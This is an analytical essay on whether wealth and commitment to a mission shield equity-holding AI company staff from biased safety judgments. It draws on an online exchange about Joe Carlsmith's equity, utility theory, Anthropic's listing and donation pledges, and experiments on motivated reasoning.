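# Do Wealth and Commitment to a Mission Protect AI Company Staff from Bias Caused by Their Equity?

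## The claim that rich and committed AI staff are hard to sway

Companies that develop frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, pay many of their staff partly in equity (shares or rights to shares). Some of these employees also help judge whether a new model is safe enough to train further or sell. If they conclude that it is too dangerous and the company stops, the stock will probably fall and they will lose money. This is a conflict of interest, because their financial interest could distort a judgment that others trust them to make. Critics want companies to pay these employees in cash instead. A common reply is that they are already rich and took the job because they care how advanced AI turns out, so the stock has little influence on them. This reply is partly a claim about human behavior, and economists, psychologists and medical researchers have studied versions of it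 in other professions.

### The exchange over Joe Carlsmith's equity

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, posted on 3 November 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith announced that he was leaving a large philanthropic funder to join Anthropic. He would help design the character of its Claude models and the written specification of that character. Carlsmith put the probability that technology like Anthropic's destroys humanity's future in double digits. He wrote that no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence, and that a time might come when Anthropic should drop out of the race. He also wrote that holding equity could make him less inclined to push for things that would hurt the company commercially. He planned to arrange his lifestyle and commitments so that he would stay comfortable if he left or if the stock lost value, but he still saw "some ongoing risk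 of distorting incentives."

Adam Scholl, commenting under the post, asked why Carlsmith felt comfortable taking equity at all. Scholl thought that one of the most basic precautions for someone whose work includes evaluating a model's character is to make sure that a finding of danger will not cost them a fortune. He had earlier raised the issue with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy whose wife is Anthropic's president. In *All of Adam_Scholl's Comments + Replies*, Scholl guessed that Karnofsky might be among the ten people who would personally lose most from a pause in AI development, and asked whether he was doing anything about it, such as selling equity. Karnofsky answered that his wife did not plan to sell all of her equity, that the decision was hers, and that the shares carried important voting rights.

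Carlsmith accepted that the conflict was real. He wrote that an equity holder who influences how the company trades off safety against commercial success loses money by choosing safety, and could lose a great deal over a decision as large as leaving the race. The problem is worst for leaders, who have the most stock and the most influence. Refusing equity would remove much of the problem, though a cash salary can also make people reluctant to anger their employer.

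He weighed this against the size of the sum, which was large enough that he did not "turn it down casually." He valued the money partly for what he could donate and partly for personal reasons, including security, freedom to change careers or fund his own projects, help for his family, and perhaps children. He wrote that he was giving weight to both altruistic and personal values, as he generally did. He planned to accept the equity for now and give it up or sell it later if his role or his view of the downsides changed. None of it had vested yet. Employees don't own promised equity until it vests, and they lose it if they leave before then, so the conflict of interest begins before they own any shares.

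Carlsmith's answer is a problem for the confident claim that wealth and commitment protect staff from bias. He expected to be financially comfortable whatever happened to the stock and had written about AI catastrophe for years, yet he still gave explicit weight to the money's personal value. He conceded only that he wanted the money for partly personal reasons. He treated it as an open risk that wanting it would bias his reading of a safety test.

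Scholl had earlier argued that companies should pay risk evaluators in cash, and Carlsmith distinguished several versions of this proposal. Frontier companies could stop giving equity to anyone, or they could pay only safety staff in cash, matching their colleagues' total pay. If companies do neither, they could pay safety staff substantially less than others, or the people around these employees could press them to give up their equity voluntarily. Carlsmith was unsure which norm would be best. He thought lower pay would make safety roles less attractive than jobs building more capable models to strong researchers who are somewhat interested in safety but also care a lot about money. In raising this concern, he conceded that money influences some of the people safety teams would like to hire.

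Other participants defended equity on different grounds, arguing that a warning may persuade colleagues more when the person giving it can say that they would all lose money together. That may be true of how colleagues receive a warning, but an evaluator won't give one if owning stock has already softened their conclusion.

Drake Thomas, who works on pretraining at Anthropic, joined the thread in the following weeks and gave a more confident answer than Carlsmith. He holds equity and believed that it did not affect his decisions much. When he argued inside the company for commercially costly steps, he did not notice his shares influencing him, and he was not sure he had ever thought about them in that setting. He reasoned that if his equity influenced him significantly, he would put much more effort into his taxes. He had also found it easy to pledge half of it to charity. He thought that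 people's social and professional surroundings distort their views far more than stock does. He guessed that a decision such as whether to live in Berkeley or San Francisco has at least ten times as much effect as equity on how someone approaches these questions.

Another participant replied that people are not aware of everything that influences them, so not thinking about money is poor evidence that money has no effect. Thomas agreed that outsiders should find this plausible. He listed biases he believed he had, including those from his social circle, his stable and prestigious job, and a wish not to hurt people's feelings, and estimated that his equity contributed "a tiny tiny fraction" of the total. He added that readers were entitled not to believe him.

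The objection defeats one of his reasons, his report that he never notices the money, but leaves others. The tax argument partly survives, because someone else could check how much effort a person spends on taxes. But that effort bears on the conscious pursuit of money, and a person can neglect their taxes and still read an ambiguous safety result generously. Social pressure could be the larger force and still leave room for a serious equity-driven bias, meaning a shift in someone's judgment of risk caused by the stock they hold in the company being judged. The two are also hard to separate in an office where nearly everyone owns the same shares, because if a colleague's optimism comes partly from the stock, so does the pressure to agree with that colleague.

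Thomas does not deny that unnoticed bias occurs at Anthropic. In a separate comment, he wrote that the company could plausibly go wrong through biased beliefs among well-meaning leaders and self-serving reports that do not feel deceptive to the people making them. He therefore disagrees with Scholl only about how much of the bias comes from equity, and neither of them offered a measurement of that.

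### Two arguments with different premises

The common defense of equity combines two arguments. The first is wealth saturation, the claim that more money matters too little to sway someone who is already rich enough. The second is mission motivation, which here means working for a goal one believes in, usually making advanced AI go well for humanity. Either argument can fail without the other, since a junior employee with student debt may be devoted to the mission and a rich executive may be indifferent to it.

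The saturation argument holds only if the value of an extra dollar falls so quickly as a person grows richer that even a swing of millions feels minor. Most economists accept that the value falls, but they disagree about how quickly.

The claim also depends on the person's fortune surviving the decision in question. Suppose two employees each own $20 million. One holds a broad mix of assets and a little company stock, while the other has $300,000 in the bank and the rest in company stock. A finding that halts the company's main product would barely affect the first employee's wealth but could wipe out most of the second's. The protection should therefore come from outside wealth, meaning what a person owns apart from stock in their employer. Carlsmith was trying to secure this when he planned to stay comfortable with the equity losing value. But he recognized that he already held other stocks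 that rise and fall with the AI industry, and that a discovery serious enough to sink Anthropic's shares could bring those down too.

The claim also depends on a less noticed premise, that equity biases people's judgment according to how much the money is worth to them. The bias might come from something else, such as a habit of siding with their own company once they have any stake in it, or the pleasure of watching a number rise. Wealth would then offer little protection, because the bias wouldn't depend on what the money could buy.

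Many of the people involved do seem to care about the mission, but it is harder to show that caring about a goal leads them to judge evidence well. Someone who badly wants AI to go safely has a reason to judge the risk accurately, and that reason should compete with the financial incentive from their stock. But the argument works only if the mission and the share price favor different choices when an important decision arises. An employee may believe that the world is safer with their company at the front of the field. To that employee, halting would be financially costly and would also appear to set back the mission, so both commitment and equity would be reasons to oppose it. Carlsmith judged Anthropic to be good for the world in expectation, though he was less sure of this than he would have liked. He was also wary of any case for the company that relied on it taking safety measures at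 crippling cost to its business.

Commitment must also last and be common enough among the staff to matter. According to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), most of Anthropic's early employees came from the community of people worried about AI safety. Former employees and others familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew past 5,000 people. A company spokesperson replied that it remained true to its vision of putting safety at the center. The staff could therefore have been motivated mainly by the mission in 2022 but no longer be so in 2026.

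### How equity could change a company's judgment of risk

Money can influence staff through deliberate self-interest. An employee may believe that a model is dangerous but keep quiet or argue for release because they know that speaking up will cost them money. Carlsmith distinguished this from bias in his reply to Scholl, saying that what is best for an equity holder may differ from what is best for the world even when the equity holder sees the facts clearly. Wealth and commitment to the mission seem to protect best against this kind of influence, because someone with a secure fortune gains little from knowingly betraying the mission, and someone devoted to it would find doing so repugnant.

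Unnoticed bias is harder to rule out. Psychologists call it motivated reasoning when people weigh evidence in a way that favors the conclusion they want, usually without noticing. Suppose a model behaves badly in 3 of 200 trials. An evaluator has to decide whether the trials were realistic, whether the 3 failures share a cause, and whether the planned safeguards would catch them. Each question has a range of defensible answers. An evaluator who leans slightly toward the reassuring end of each range will produce a reassuring report that contains no false statements. Integrity offers limited help because the evaluator never faces a choice that looks dishonest. Commitment to the mission could even make the bias worse by convincing people that they aren't prone to it.

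Selection can bias the overall opinion of a company's staff even if no individual is biased. Equity attracts people who expect the company to thrive, and vesting rewards those who stay. People who come to think the work too dangerous may leave, and those who remain are then more confident on average, even though none of them has changed their mind. Wealth may strengthen this effect, because an employee with money outside the company can afford to resign on principle. Commitment to the mission could work in either direction, depending on whether worried people conclude that they do more good inside or outside the company. Companies can also screen for motive when they hire. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described an interview question Anthropic has used about its stock becoming worthless. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whose fortune it put at $15.5 billion,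 had expressed concern about the effects of the company's enormous financial incentives.

Physicians and financial analysts are the usual comparison for AI company staff because their position has the same structure. A patient or an investor relies on an expert judgment they cannot easily check, and the expert may gain from giving one answer over another. Both professions also leave records, so researchers can compare payments with prescriptions, or business ties with forecasts. Concern about such ties already shapes proposals for AI. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that independent experts should verify AI companies' safety claims because company self-assessment has a mixed record in many industries. They want these auditors to disclose their financial relationships and observe a cooling-off period when they move between auditing and the industry.

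Some people think the stakes set AI staff apart from these professionals. A participant in the Carlsmith thread doubted that anyone was right for the job if equity could sway them when human survival was at stake. The reply was that methods for measuring AI risk are so poor that survival will seldom be obviously at stake in any particular decision, and that honorable people tend to rationalize when the facts are that unclear. The reply seems right about the usual case. Shares would be worthless to an employee who knew that a release would kill everyone, but actual decisions concern small and disputed probabilities, often with a competitor close behind, so the risk of extinction is a less clear guide to what to do. AI staff also face a sharper conflict in one way, because a senior employee's decisions can move the value of their own stock, as both Scholl and Carlsmith noted, whereas a doctor's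 prescription hardly moves a drug company's share price.

Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November 2026 shows how much money its staff had in equity. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports that the company offered shares at $83 and that they ended the first day at $97.17, which valued the company at $1.27 trillion. Employees held about 1.8 billion options to buy shares at an average price of $2.91, and more than 1.1 billion other units of equity pay. *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026) puts the combined holdings of roughly 5,300 employees at $232 billion, or about $44 million each on average. The holdings were very unequal. Cameron cites estimates that up to 2,800 employees held more than $10 million and 600 early employees held more than $100 million. Before a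 listing, staff of a private company turn shares into cash mainly through tender offers, which are arranged sales of some of their shares to investors. Thomas wrote in late 2025 that he had not yet had an opportunity to sell any. At the listing, employees other than the founders could sell a limited part of their holdings from the first day, according to *Anthropic IPO creates over 5,000 of its employees millionaires* (IANS, 2026). The rest stayed exposed to changes in the share price. *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (Faridi, 2026) reports that the stock closed at $81.91 on 24 November. An employee with $10 million of shares at the first day's close had lost about $1.6 million in five days. The price had recovered to $91.88 by 4 December, according to *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading* (EconoTimes, 2026).

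### What would count for or against each argument

Among people with the same amount riding on a judgment, wealth saturation predicts that bias shrinks as outside wealth grows, and mission motivation predicts that it shrinks as commitment grows. A fair test of either has to hold the stake constant, which is hard to do at an AI company. Anthropic had fewer than 1,000 employees at the end of 2024, according to IANS, so more than four in five of its present staff arrived later. The early employees tend to have the largest fortunes, the largest remaining stakes and the closest ties to the AI safety community. If they judged risk more soberly than recent hires, either wealth or commitment could be the reason. If they judged it less soberly, their larger stakes might be hiding a real protective effect. Cleaner comparisons have to come from laboratory experiments and other professions, though that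 evidence is less directly relevant to AI.

Detecting selection requires comparing people who joined a company and stayed with those who declined to join or left. Every employee could pass a test for bias while the company as a whole leaned toward optimism, because the pessimists had left.

Each argument also has a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, money no longer sways a sufficiently rich or committed person at all. In the weak form, it sways them less than it would sway someone poorer or less committed. Suppose people with $10 million in the bank shade their professional judgments when another $1 million depends on the answer. That would refute the strong form of the wealth argument but not the weak form, since people with $100,000 might shade theirs far more for the same $1 million. To refute the weak form, a study would have to compare the two groups and find that the richer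 one is at least as biased. Similarly, finding that money sways one devoted employee would prove little about whether devotion reduces bias.

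## What economic theory says about the next million dollars

The marginal utility of money is the value a person gets from one more dollar, given what they already have. An extra thousand dollars makes more difference to someone behind on the rent than to someone with a large brokerage account. The wealth saturation argument depends on how quickly this value falls as a person gets richer.

### The utility formula

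The standard formula gives the utility u that a person gets from wealth w:

u(w) = w^(1−γ) / (1−γ), with u(w) = ln w when γ = 1

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and γ (gamma) is relative risk aversion, which sets how fast marginal utility falls as wealth rises. The marginal utility of a dollar at wealth w is w^(−γ). A person with ten times another's wealth therefore gets a tenth as much utility from an extra dollar at γ = 1, a hundredth at γ = 2 and a thousandth at γ = 3. At γ = 0, the dollar is worth the same to both. γ is called risk aversion because a person with a high γ would suffer more from losing a sum than they would benefit from winning it, and so turns down even bets.

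At γ = 1, every doubling of wealth adds the same utility, so going from $10 million to $20 million adds as much as going from $1 million to $2 million. Above γ = 1, each doubling adds less than the one before, and utility approaches a ceiling. At γ = 2, a person with $2 million would gain no more from unlimited wealth than they gained from their second million. The formula therefore produces something like saturation only if γ is well above 1.

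### Estimates of γ

Economists can estimate γ from how people respond to a raise. If marginal utility fell quickly, workers who got a permanent raise would soon have enough money and would cut their hours sharply. In the simplest case, a 1 percent raise makes an hour of work pay 1 percent more but lowers the value of each dollar by γ percent, so people work more if γ is below 1 and less if it is above 1. Chetty (2006), in *A Bound on Risk Aversion Using Labor Supply Elasticities*, applied a fuller version of this reasoning to thirty-three sets of estimates of how wages and unearned income affect work. The values of γ ranged from 0.15 to 1.78 and averaged 0.71. The average rose to 0.97 when he assumed the strongest plausible tendency for people to value spending more when they work more. For γ to exceed 2, raises would have to reduce work more sharply than any of the studies found.

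*The Marginal Utility of Income* (Layard, Mayraz and Nickell, 2007) estimated γ from people's reports of their own happiness. It used six large surveys, covering more than 50 countries between 1972 and 2005, to find the γ that best fitted the relationship between household income and reported happiness. The surveys gave values from 1.19 to 1.34, and 1.26 when combined. People might use the happiness scale in a way that exaggerates how fast utility levels off, but correcting for this lowered the combined estimate only to 1.24.

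Neither estimate comes from people with $20 million. Chetty's evidence concerns ordinary workers, while Layard and colleagues kept only respondents aged 30 to 55 and dropped those whose incomes were furthest from what their other characteristics predicted. Applying these values to AI staff assumes that γ stays the same at levels of wealth far above those in the data. Surveys of happiness among the rich are a more direct check on that assumption.

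Wanting money is also different from enjoying it. Layard and colleagues tried to measure the utility people experience, and they note that people often make decisions using wrong forecasts of that utility. For a conflict of interest, the forecast matters more than the experience. A researcher may be no happier with $20 million than with $11 million and still badly want to keep the extra $9 million.

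Some published values of γ are much higher, and Layard and colleagues cite estimates from choices under risk that range from 0 to more than 10. A γ of 10 would make the saturation argument easy to defend. But Chetty takes the gap between his results and those from insurance and asset markets as evidence that the standard model can't explain many choices people make under risk. Someone may buy too much insurance just because they hate losses, in which case the purchase would be poor evidence of how much they want another million dollars.

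### A researcher and an analyst

In an invented example, an AI researcher has $2 million of outside wealth and $18 million of company stock. A cautious decision about a model would halve the stock's value and reduce the researcher's wealth from $20 million to $11 million. A financial analyst with $2 million will earn a $200,000 bonus for a favorable forecast. In dollars, the researcher has 45 times as much at stake as the analyst.

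Each person's stake in utility is the difference in u between their two outcomes. At γ = 1 the researcher's stake is ln(20/11), or 0.60, and the analyst's is ln(2.2/2), or 0.095, so the researcher's is about six times as large. The table gives the researcher's stake as a multiple of the analyst's for several values of γ. Its last column is for a researcher who also has $20 million but keeps only $2 million of it in company stock.

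| γ | $18 million in company stock | $2 million in company stock |
|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 11 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 6.3 | 0.54 |
| 1.26 | 3.8 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.006 |

With $18 million in company stock, the researcher has slightly less at stake than the analyst at γ = 2 and about an eighth as much at γ = 3. Their stakes are equal at a γ just under 2. All the average estimates above are lower than that, and at those values the researcher has more at stake than the analyst, often several times more. Someone who believes γ is 3 for rich people could reasonably reply that the researcher faces less temptation than an ordinary professional. But the stake is above zero at every γ, so the formula doesn't support the stronger claim that money stops swaying the rich altogether.

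The example also assumes that the researcher alone controls the decision. If their report had only a one in ten chance of changing what the company did, the expected stake would be a tenth as large, or about 60 percent of the analyst's at γ = 1. This is somewhat reassuring about junior evaluators, but much less so about executives who can make the decision themselves. The formula measures only what a person stands to lose, not how much that distorts their judgment.

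### Wealth held in one stock

The researcher in the last column is as rich as the first researcher but has sold most of their stock and spread the proceeds over other assets, so the same decision takes them only from $20 million to $19 million. At γ = 1, their stake falls to about half the analyst's and is nearly twelve times smaller than before the sale. So a person's stake depends on how concentrated their wealth is, as well as how large it is.

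Most of that reduction comes from having fewer dollars at stake. Enough outside wealth also protects someone who keeps all their stock, but the amount needed is large. At γ = 1, the researcher would need $81 million outside the company before a $9 million loss mattered as little to them as the bonus does to the analyst.

Economists have studied concentrated stock mainly to work out what it is worth to the person who holds it. Hall and Murphy (2002), in *Stock Options for Undiversified Executives*, considered executives who have much of their wealth in their employer and can't sell or hedge their options. Their follow-up, *The Trouble with Stock Options*, points out that most options go to people below the top executives, and that options often cost a company more than they are worth to the risk-averse workers who receive them. Suppose, again hypothetically, that the researcher's $18 million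 of stock is equally likely to fall to $9 million or rise to $27 million. At γ = 2, the researcher would trade it for about $14 million in cash. They would accept this discount because losing $9 million would matter more to them than gaining $9 million, not because they care less about the stock than its price suggests. They would therefore feel the loss especially keenly if a cautious decision sank the stock.

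AI staff have had limited chances to diversify and have not always wanted them. In February 2026, Anthropic opened a tender offer for up to $6 billion of shares held by current and former employees. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* described buyers struggling to find staff who would sell, apparently because many thought the company was worth more than its valuation. An employee in the thread about Joe Carlsmith's equity believed that many colleagues, though rich enough to diversify, had put money from earlier sales back into the company by exercising more stock options. Tax considerations made this attractive to people who planned to donate, because they could give much more if the shares rose.

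Since the listing, rules have also restricted sales. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, reports that most holders face a lockup of up to 180 days, during which they can't sell most of their shares. The cofounders' lockup lasts up to 365 days, although some of their shares may become eligible for sale about halfway through. Until their lockups end, many employees with large fortunes on paper are more like the researcher in the first column than the one in the second.

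### What the formula leaves out

The formula uses only total wealth, but people also judge gains and losses against a reference point, such as last month's balance or the highest price they have seen. They tend to mind a loss more than they would enjoy an equal gain, which is called loss aversion. In the invented example, the researcher would lose money they already have, while the analyst would only miss a bonus. If losses count double, the researcher's stake at γ = 2 rises from slightly below the analyst's to nearly twice the analyst's.

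A new stock market listing creates many reference points. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50, above the $83 offer price, according to Canelakes. An employee whose options cost $3 each could still feel poorer if the price fell to $90 after they had come to think of their shares as worth $111.50.

Spending commitments can make a moderate loss hurt more than the formula predicts. *Consumption Commitments, Unemployment Durations, and Local Risk Aversion* models people who have bought things, such as a house, that are costly to give up. After a moderate loss of income, they keep the house and have to make all their cuts elsewhere. After a very large loss, they would move and could spread the cuts more evenly. The estimated γ for moderate losses was about ten times the value for large ones. The study was of unemployed workers, but an employee who takes on a mortgage because of their shares could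 be in a similar position. Carlsmith's plan to keep his commitments low enough to live comfortably without the equity would guard against this.

The theory also leaves out status. People compare their wealth with that of their peers, and there is always someone richer. A cautious decision might not change an employee's rank among colleagues, since everyone's shares would fall together, but it might lower their standing relative to friends at a rival company that carried on.

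Shares also give founders control. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) explains that the seven cofounders together hold 50.1 percent of the vote on most shareholder matters through a special share. Each keeps a say in how to cast that vote as long as they retain 2 percent of the ordinary shares they had at the listing. A separate trust limits this control because it can appoint most of the board, but a founder could give away 98 percent of their stock and still help run the company. Someone who wants influence over how AI develops may want it just as much with $10 billion as with $10 million.

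### Money meant for charity

The saturation argument usually assumes that employees would spend the money on themselves. Many Anthropic staff plan to give much of it away, and for them the value of another dollar may fall much more slowly. For example, if a charity can protect a child from malaria at a fixed price, a donor's second $10 million protects as many children as the first. Someone who cares only about the children should value both gifts equally, as if γ were 0. Returns do fall when a cause receives more money than it can use well, but that depends far more on total giving than on one donor's wealth.

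Some people think about giving differently. *Diminishing Marginal Utility Revisited* used hypothetical choices to estimate γ for several kinds of curvature. The medians ranged from 0.6 to 13.2, and utility leveled off fastest in situations involving altruism. This is consistent with people getting most of the satisfaction they want from a modest gift. Effective altruism, a movement that urges people to donate where their money does the most good, encourages a view much closer to the constant-value one. Transformer describes many links between the movement and Anthropic, including nearly 30 employees who registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February 2026. Utility could therefore level off most slowly among the staff most devoted to doing good.

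Anthropic's seven cofounders have made the largest pledges. *Anthropic's billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth* (Fore, 2026) reported the pledge in January 2026, when Forbes estimated each founder's fortune at about $3.7 billion. *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that by October each held about 240 million shares, worth $14 billion. At the $83 offer price, the seven pledges total $112 billion. Anthropic's filing describes them as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, with no fixed timing or recipients.

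If the founders keep these promises, each will have about $4 billion of stock left at the offer price. Suppose a founder owned nothing else and a cautious decision halved the stock's value. At γ = 1, the founder's stake in utility would be about seven times the analyst's. It would be the same if the founder had kept every share, because only proportions matter at γ = 1. At γ = 2, it would be less than a hundredth of the analyst's. For people this rich, the theory can give almost any answer depending on γ, which economists have estimated from ordinary incomes.

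Other staff can join a donation program, and about half of them have. Canelakes reports that the company adds three shares for every share pledged by longer-serving employees and one for every share pledged by newer ones. She cites a TechCrunch estimate that employees have pledged about $23 billion of stock, which would bring in about $53 billion in matching shares at $95 a share. AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) notes that the company pays the match in its own stock, so the charities' gain also rises and falls with the share price.

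Suppose the invented researcher pledges half of their $18 million of stock and receives a three-for-one match. Their personal wealth is now $11 million, and the cautious decision would reduce it to $6.5 million. At γ = 1, their personal stake falls only slightly, from 0.60 to 0.53. At γ = 2, it grows by about half, because each dollar matters more to them when they have fewer. The cautious decision would also reduce the amount going to charity from $36 million to $18 million. A pledge is good evidence that someone cares about more than their own comfort, and it may reflect something about their character that the formula can't capture. But the researcher still has a financial reason to hope that the model is safe, and now has a charitable reason too.

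An altruist should weigh those donations against the harm that a dangerous model could do, and a large and obvious harm would outweigh them. But when the evidence is unclear, thinking of the good that $18 million could do might make the reassuring interpretation a little more attractive.

### Whether colleagues' pledges make one's own unimportant

Drake Thomas, the Anthropic employee who thought equity contributed a tiny fraction of his bias, anticipated part of this objection. He has made a legally binding pledge to donate half his equity and expects to donate most of the rest. He accepted that having donations depend on Anthropic's success is a source of bias, but argued that his own shares hardly add to it, because his colleagues hold vastly more stock and want to support similar causes. He estimated that he would have 99 percent as much altruistic reason to want the company to succeed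 if he had no equity.

The arithmetic supports him. If about 2,650 employees have pledged $23 billion and will attract $53 billion in matches, the average participant accounts for about $29 million of the combined $76 billion, or 0.04 percent. His colleagues won't all choose causes that he values as much as his own, but even if he considered a dollar of their giving worth only four cents of his, his own donations would make up less than 1 percent of the total value at stake for him.

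This doesn't work as well for a founder. One founder's pledge is worth about $16 billion at the offer price, roughly 9 percent of all founder pledges, staff pledges and matches combined. If that founder valued a dollar of other people's giving as much as ten cents of their own, their own pledge would make up about half of the value they had at stake. People may also care about choosing where the money goes and giving it themselves, which would make colleagues' donations a poor substitute for their own.

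Thomas shows that giving up his shares would remove little of his altruistic incentive, because that incentive is very large whether or not he owns any. Adam Scholl's proposal to pay risk evaluators in cash would therefore barely reduce that incentive in anyone who cares about the same charities. It would still remove their personal stake, which colleagues' pledges do not reduce.

The same reasoning applies to people outside the company. According to Transformer, Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, has written that its employees could become a major source of donations for nonprofits that might review its safety claims. A reviewer at such a nonprofit might have a reason to want the share price to hold up even without owning stock. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, refuses money from AI companies and their executives. AsiaOne reports that Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna,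 who fund many AI safety organizations and invested early in Anthropic, moved their stake into a nonprofit to avoid profiting personally. But the causes they support will presumably still have more money if Anthropic does well.

### Sam Bankman-Fried

Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, held an extreme form of the constant-value view. In interviews before FTX collapsed in 2022, he said that money's value to him was close to linear (γ near 0) because he intended to give it away. A person who really thinks this way wants the next million as much with $10 billion as with nothing.

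Someone with γ = 0 also has no reason to avoid large risks. They would accept a bet with a 51 percent chance of doubling everything they own and a 49 percent chance of losing it all, because the average result is a 2 percent gain. Someone with γ = 1 would refuse it. The person with γ = 0 would accept the bet again after each win, and would have about a 1 in 840 chance of still owning anything after ten rounds.

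Bankman-Fried was a billionaire, had promised to fund effective altruist causes, and committed fraud. Transformer describes how FTX's failure hurt nonprofits that had relied on grants from its charitable fund. His case disproves the claim that a great fortune and a declared mission together guarantee honest conduct with money. It can't show how often they fail, or whether they make misconduct less likely on average, because donors who think about money as he did but run honest businesses don't become famous for it.

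The case also doesn't prove that his view of money led to the fraud. He spent heavily on private jets and a penthouse in the Bahamas, so what he said about charity may not reflect what he wanted. And fraud is deliberate, unlike most motivated reasoning.

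## Laboratory experiments on whether larger stakes produce more bias

The saturation argument holds only if bias rises and falls with what the money is worth to a person. Experimenters can test this by assigning financial interests at random and varying the amounts. Most results count against a proportional relationship. Trivial interests are enough to shift people's judgments, and much larger ones often have little more effect.

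### Bias from taking a side

Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, paired 98 MBA students as plaintiff and defendant in a $100,000 lawsuit over a collision between a motorcycle and a car. Both students in a pair read the same 27 pages of evidence and guessed what a judge had awarded, with a reward for coming close. They then had 30 minutes to agree on a settlement, and paid legal fees for every five minutes of delay. The judge had awarded $30,560, and in pairs that received no other instructions, the plaintiff's guess averaged $21,783 higher than the defendant's.

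These students were bargaining over points toward a course grade, and earlier experiments with the same case suggested that cash produced similar results. An inflated guess earned them nothing and probably left them worse off, because pairs who disagreed about what the judge would decide found it harder to settle, and 35 percent of these pairs ran out of time.

Babcock and colleagues asked the remaining pairs to list the weaknesses in their own case before guessing. The gap fell to $4,676, and only 4 percent of these pairs failed to settle. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997), a review of this research, attributes the bias to selective evaluation of information, which listing weaknesses would counteract. In earlier experiments, telling participants about the bias had not helped. Participants expected their opponents to be biased but thought they were immune themselves.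 That is a reason for caution about Drake Thomas's estimate that equity contributes only a tiny fraction of his own bias.

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, varied the financial incentives. They put 112 people in groups of four, each with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each side. The agents first advised their clients on what a company was worth. Each agent then gave the experimenters a valuation that the clients did not see, and earned $3 if it was within $3 million of the $14 million estimated by a panel of accounting and finance professors. Sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8 million.

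Some agents received a flat $9, some earned more if their client got a good price, and some could earn up to $10 in further business if their client chose to award it. The type of pay did not significantly affect the agents' private valuations. But the experiment had only 56 agents spread over six combinations of side and pay, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. A follow-up gave clearer evidence that bias doesn't require a financial interest. All 56 of its agents received the flat fee and had nothing to gain from their client's success, yet sellers' agents valued the company at $16.5 million and buyers' agents at $11.3 million.

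The agents knew their role had affected them but greatly underestimated how much. In the experiment with varied pay, buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their valuations by $0.13 million on average, but their valuations were $4.2 million below the professors'.

Moore and colleagues also gave 139 professional auditors five difficult accounting cases. No money depended on their answers. Auditors who imagined that the company had hired them approved its accounting 29 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for those who imagined working for an outside investor.

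An evaluator at an AI company also has a side. Adam Scholl's proposal to pay risk evaluators in cash would remove their equity, but they would still work for the company whose model they judge. Outside wealth wouldn't protect them from this bias either, since the bias doesn't seem to come mainly from wanting money.

### Wishful thinking when the stakes vary

Experiments in which people first argue for a high price can't isolate the effect of wanting something to be true, because those people also have the arguments for it fresh in mind. In *Wishful Thinking*, Mayraz (2011) had 145 Oxford students look at charts of past wheat prices and predict the price at a later date, without arguing for any price first. About half played farmers, who earned more if the price turned out high, and the rest played bakers, who earned more if it turned out low. Everyone could also earn a bonus for accuracy,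 and no prediction could change the price. Farmers still predicted prices £452 higher than bakers did, on a scale from £4,000 to £16,000. The gap was £390 when the analysis included 13 students who admitted shading their answers.

Mayraz explains the result with a formula that makes the saturation argument's premise precise:

q(s) ∝ p(s) · e^(ψ f(s))

Here p(s) is the probability a person would give an outcome s if they had no stake in it, and q(s) is the probability they actually give it. The term f(s) is what the outcome is worth to them, and ψ (psi) measures how optimistic they are. If f(s) is the utility of the outcome, the same sum of money should distort a rich person's beliefs less than a poor person's.

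For example, suppose that a neutral reading of the evidence implies a 20 percent chance of bad news for the invented researcher and analyst. At γ = 1 and ψ = 1, the researcher with $18 million of company stock would put the chance at about 12 percent and the analyst at about 18.5 percent. The value of ψ is arbitrary, but for any positive value, the researcher distorts the odds more than the analyst does because the researcher has more utility at stake.

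Mayraz tested the effect of stakes by halving what the wheat price was worth to students in two sessions. The gap between farmers and bakers was £260 in those sessions and £495 in the others. This is close to what the formula predicts, but the low-stakes estimate came from only 24 students and was too imprecise to rule out that halving the stakes had no effect.

Varying the accuracy bonus gave a clearer result. Some economists model wishful thinking as people weighing the comfort of an optimistic belief against the harm of being wrong. Under the best-known model of this kind, raising the maximum bonus from £1 to £5 should have cut the bias to a fifth of its size. Instead, the estimated gap rose from £298 to £645, an increase that could be due to chance.

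Huseynov, Taylor and Martinez (2022), in *Farmers and Bakers*, tried to replicate Mayraz's finding with 181 people online and got the opposite result, with bakers predicting prices $427 higher than farmers did. But the study describes only a participation fee and a $10 reward for accuracy, with no payment tied to the wheat price. If the farmers and bakers had only imaginary profits, the experiment is a poor test of whether real profits bias belief. The researchers also asked cattle producers to predict the market price of bulls while playing buyers or sellers. The producers were biased toward optimism, but the bias disappeared when they received more data about the animals.

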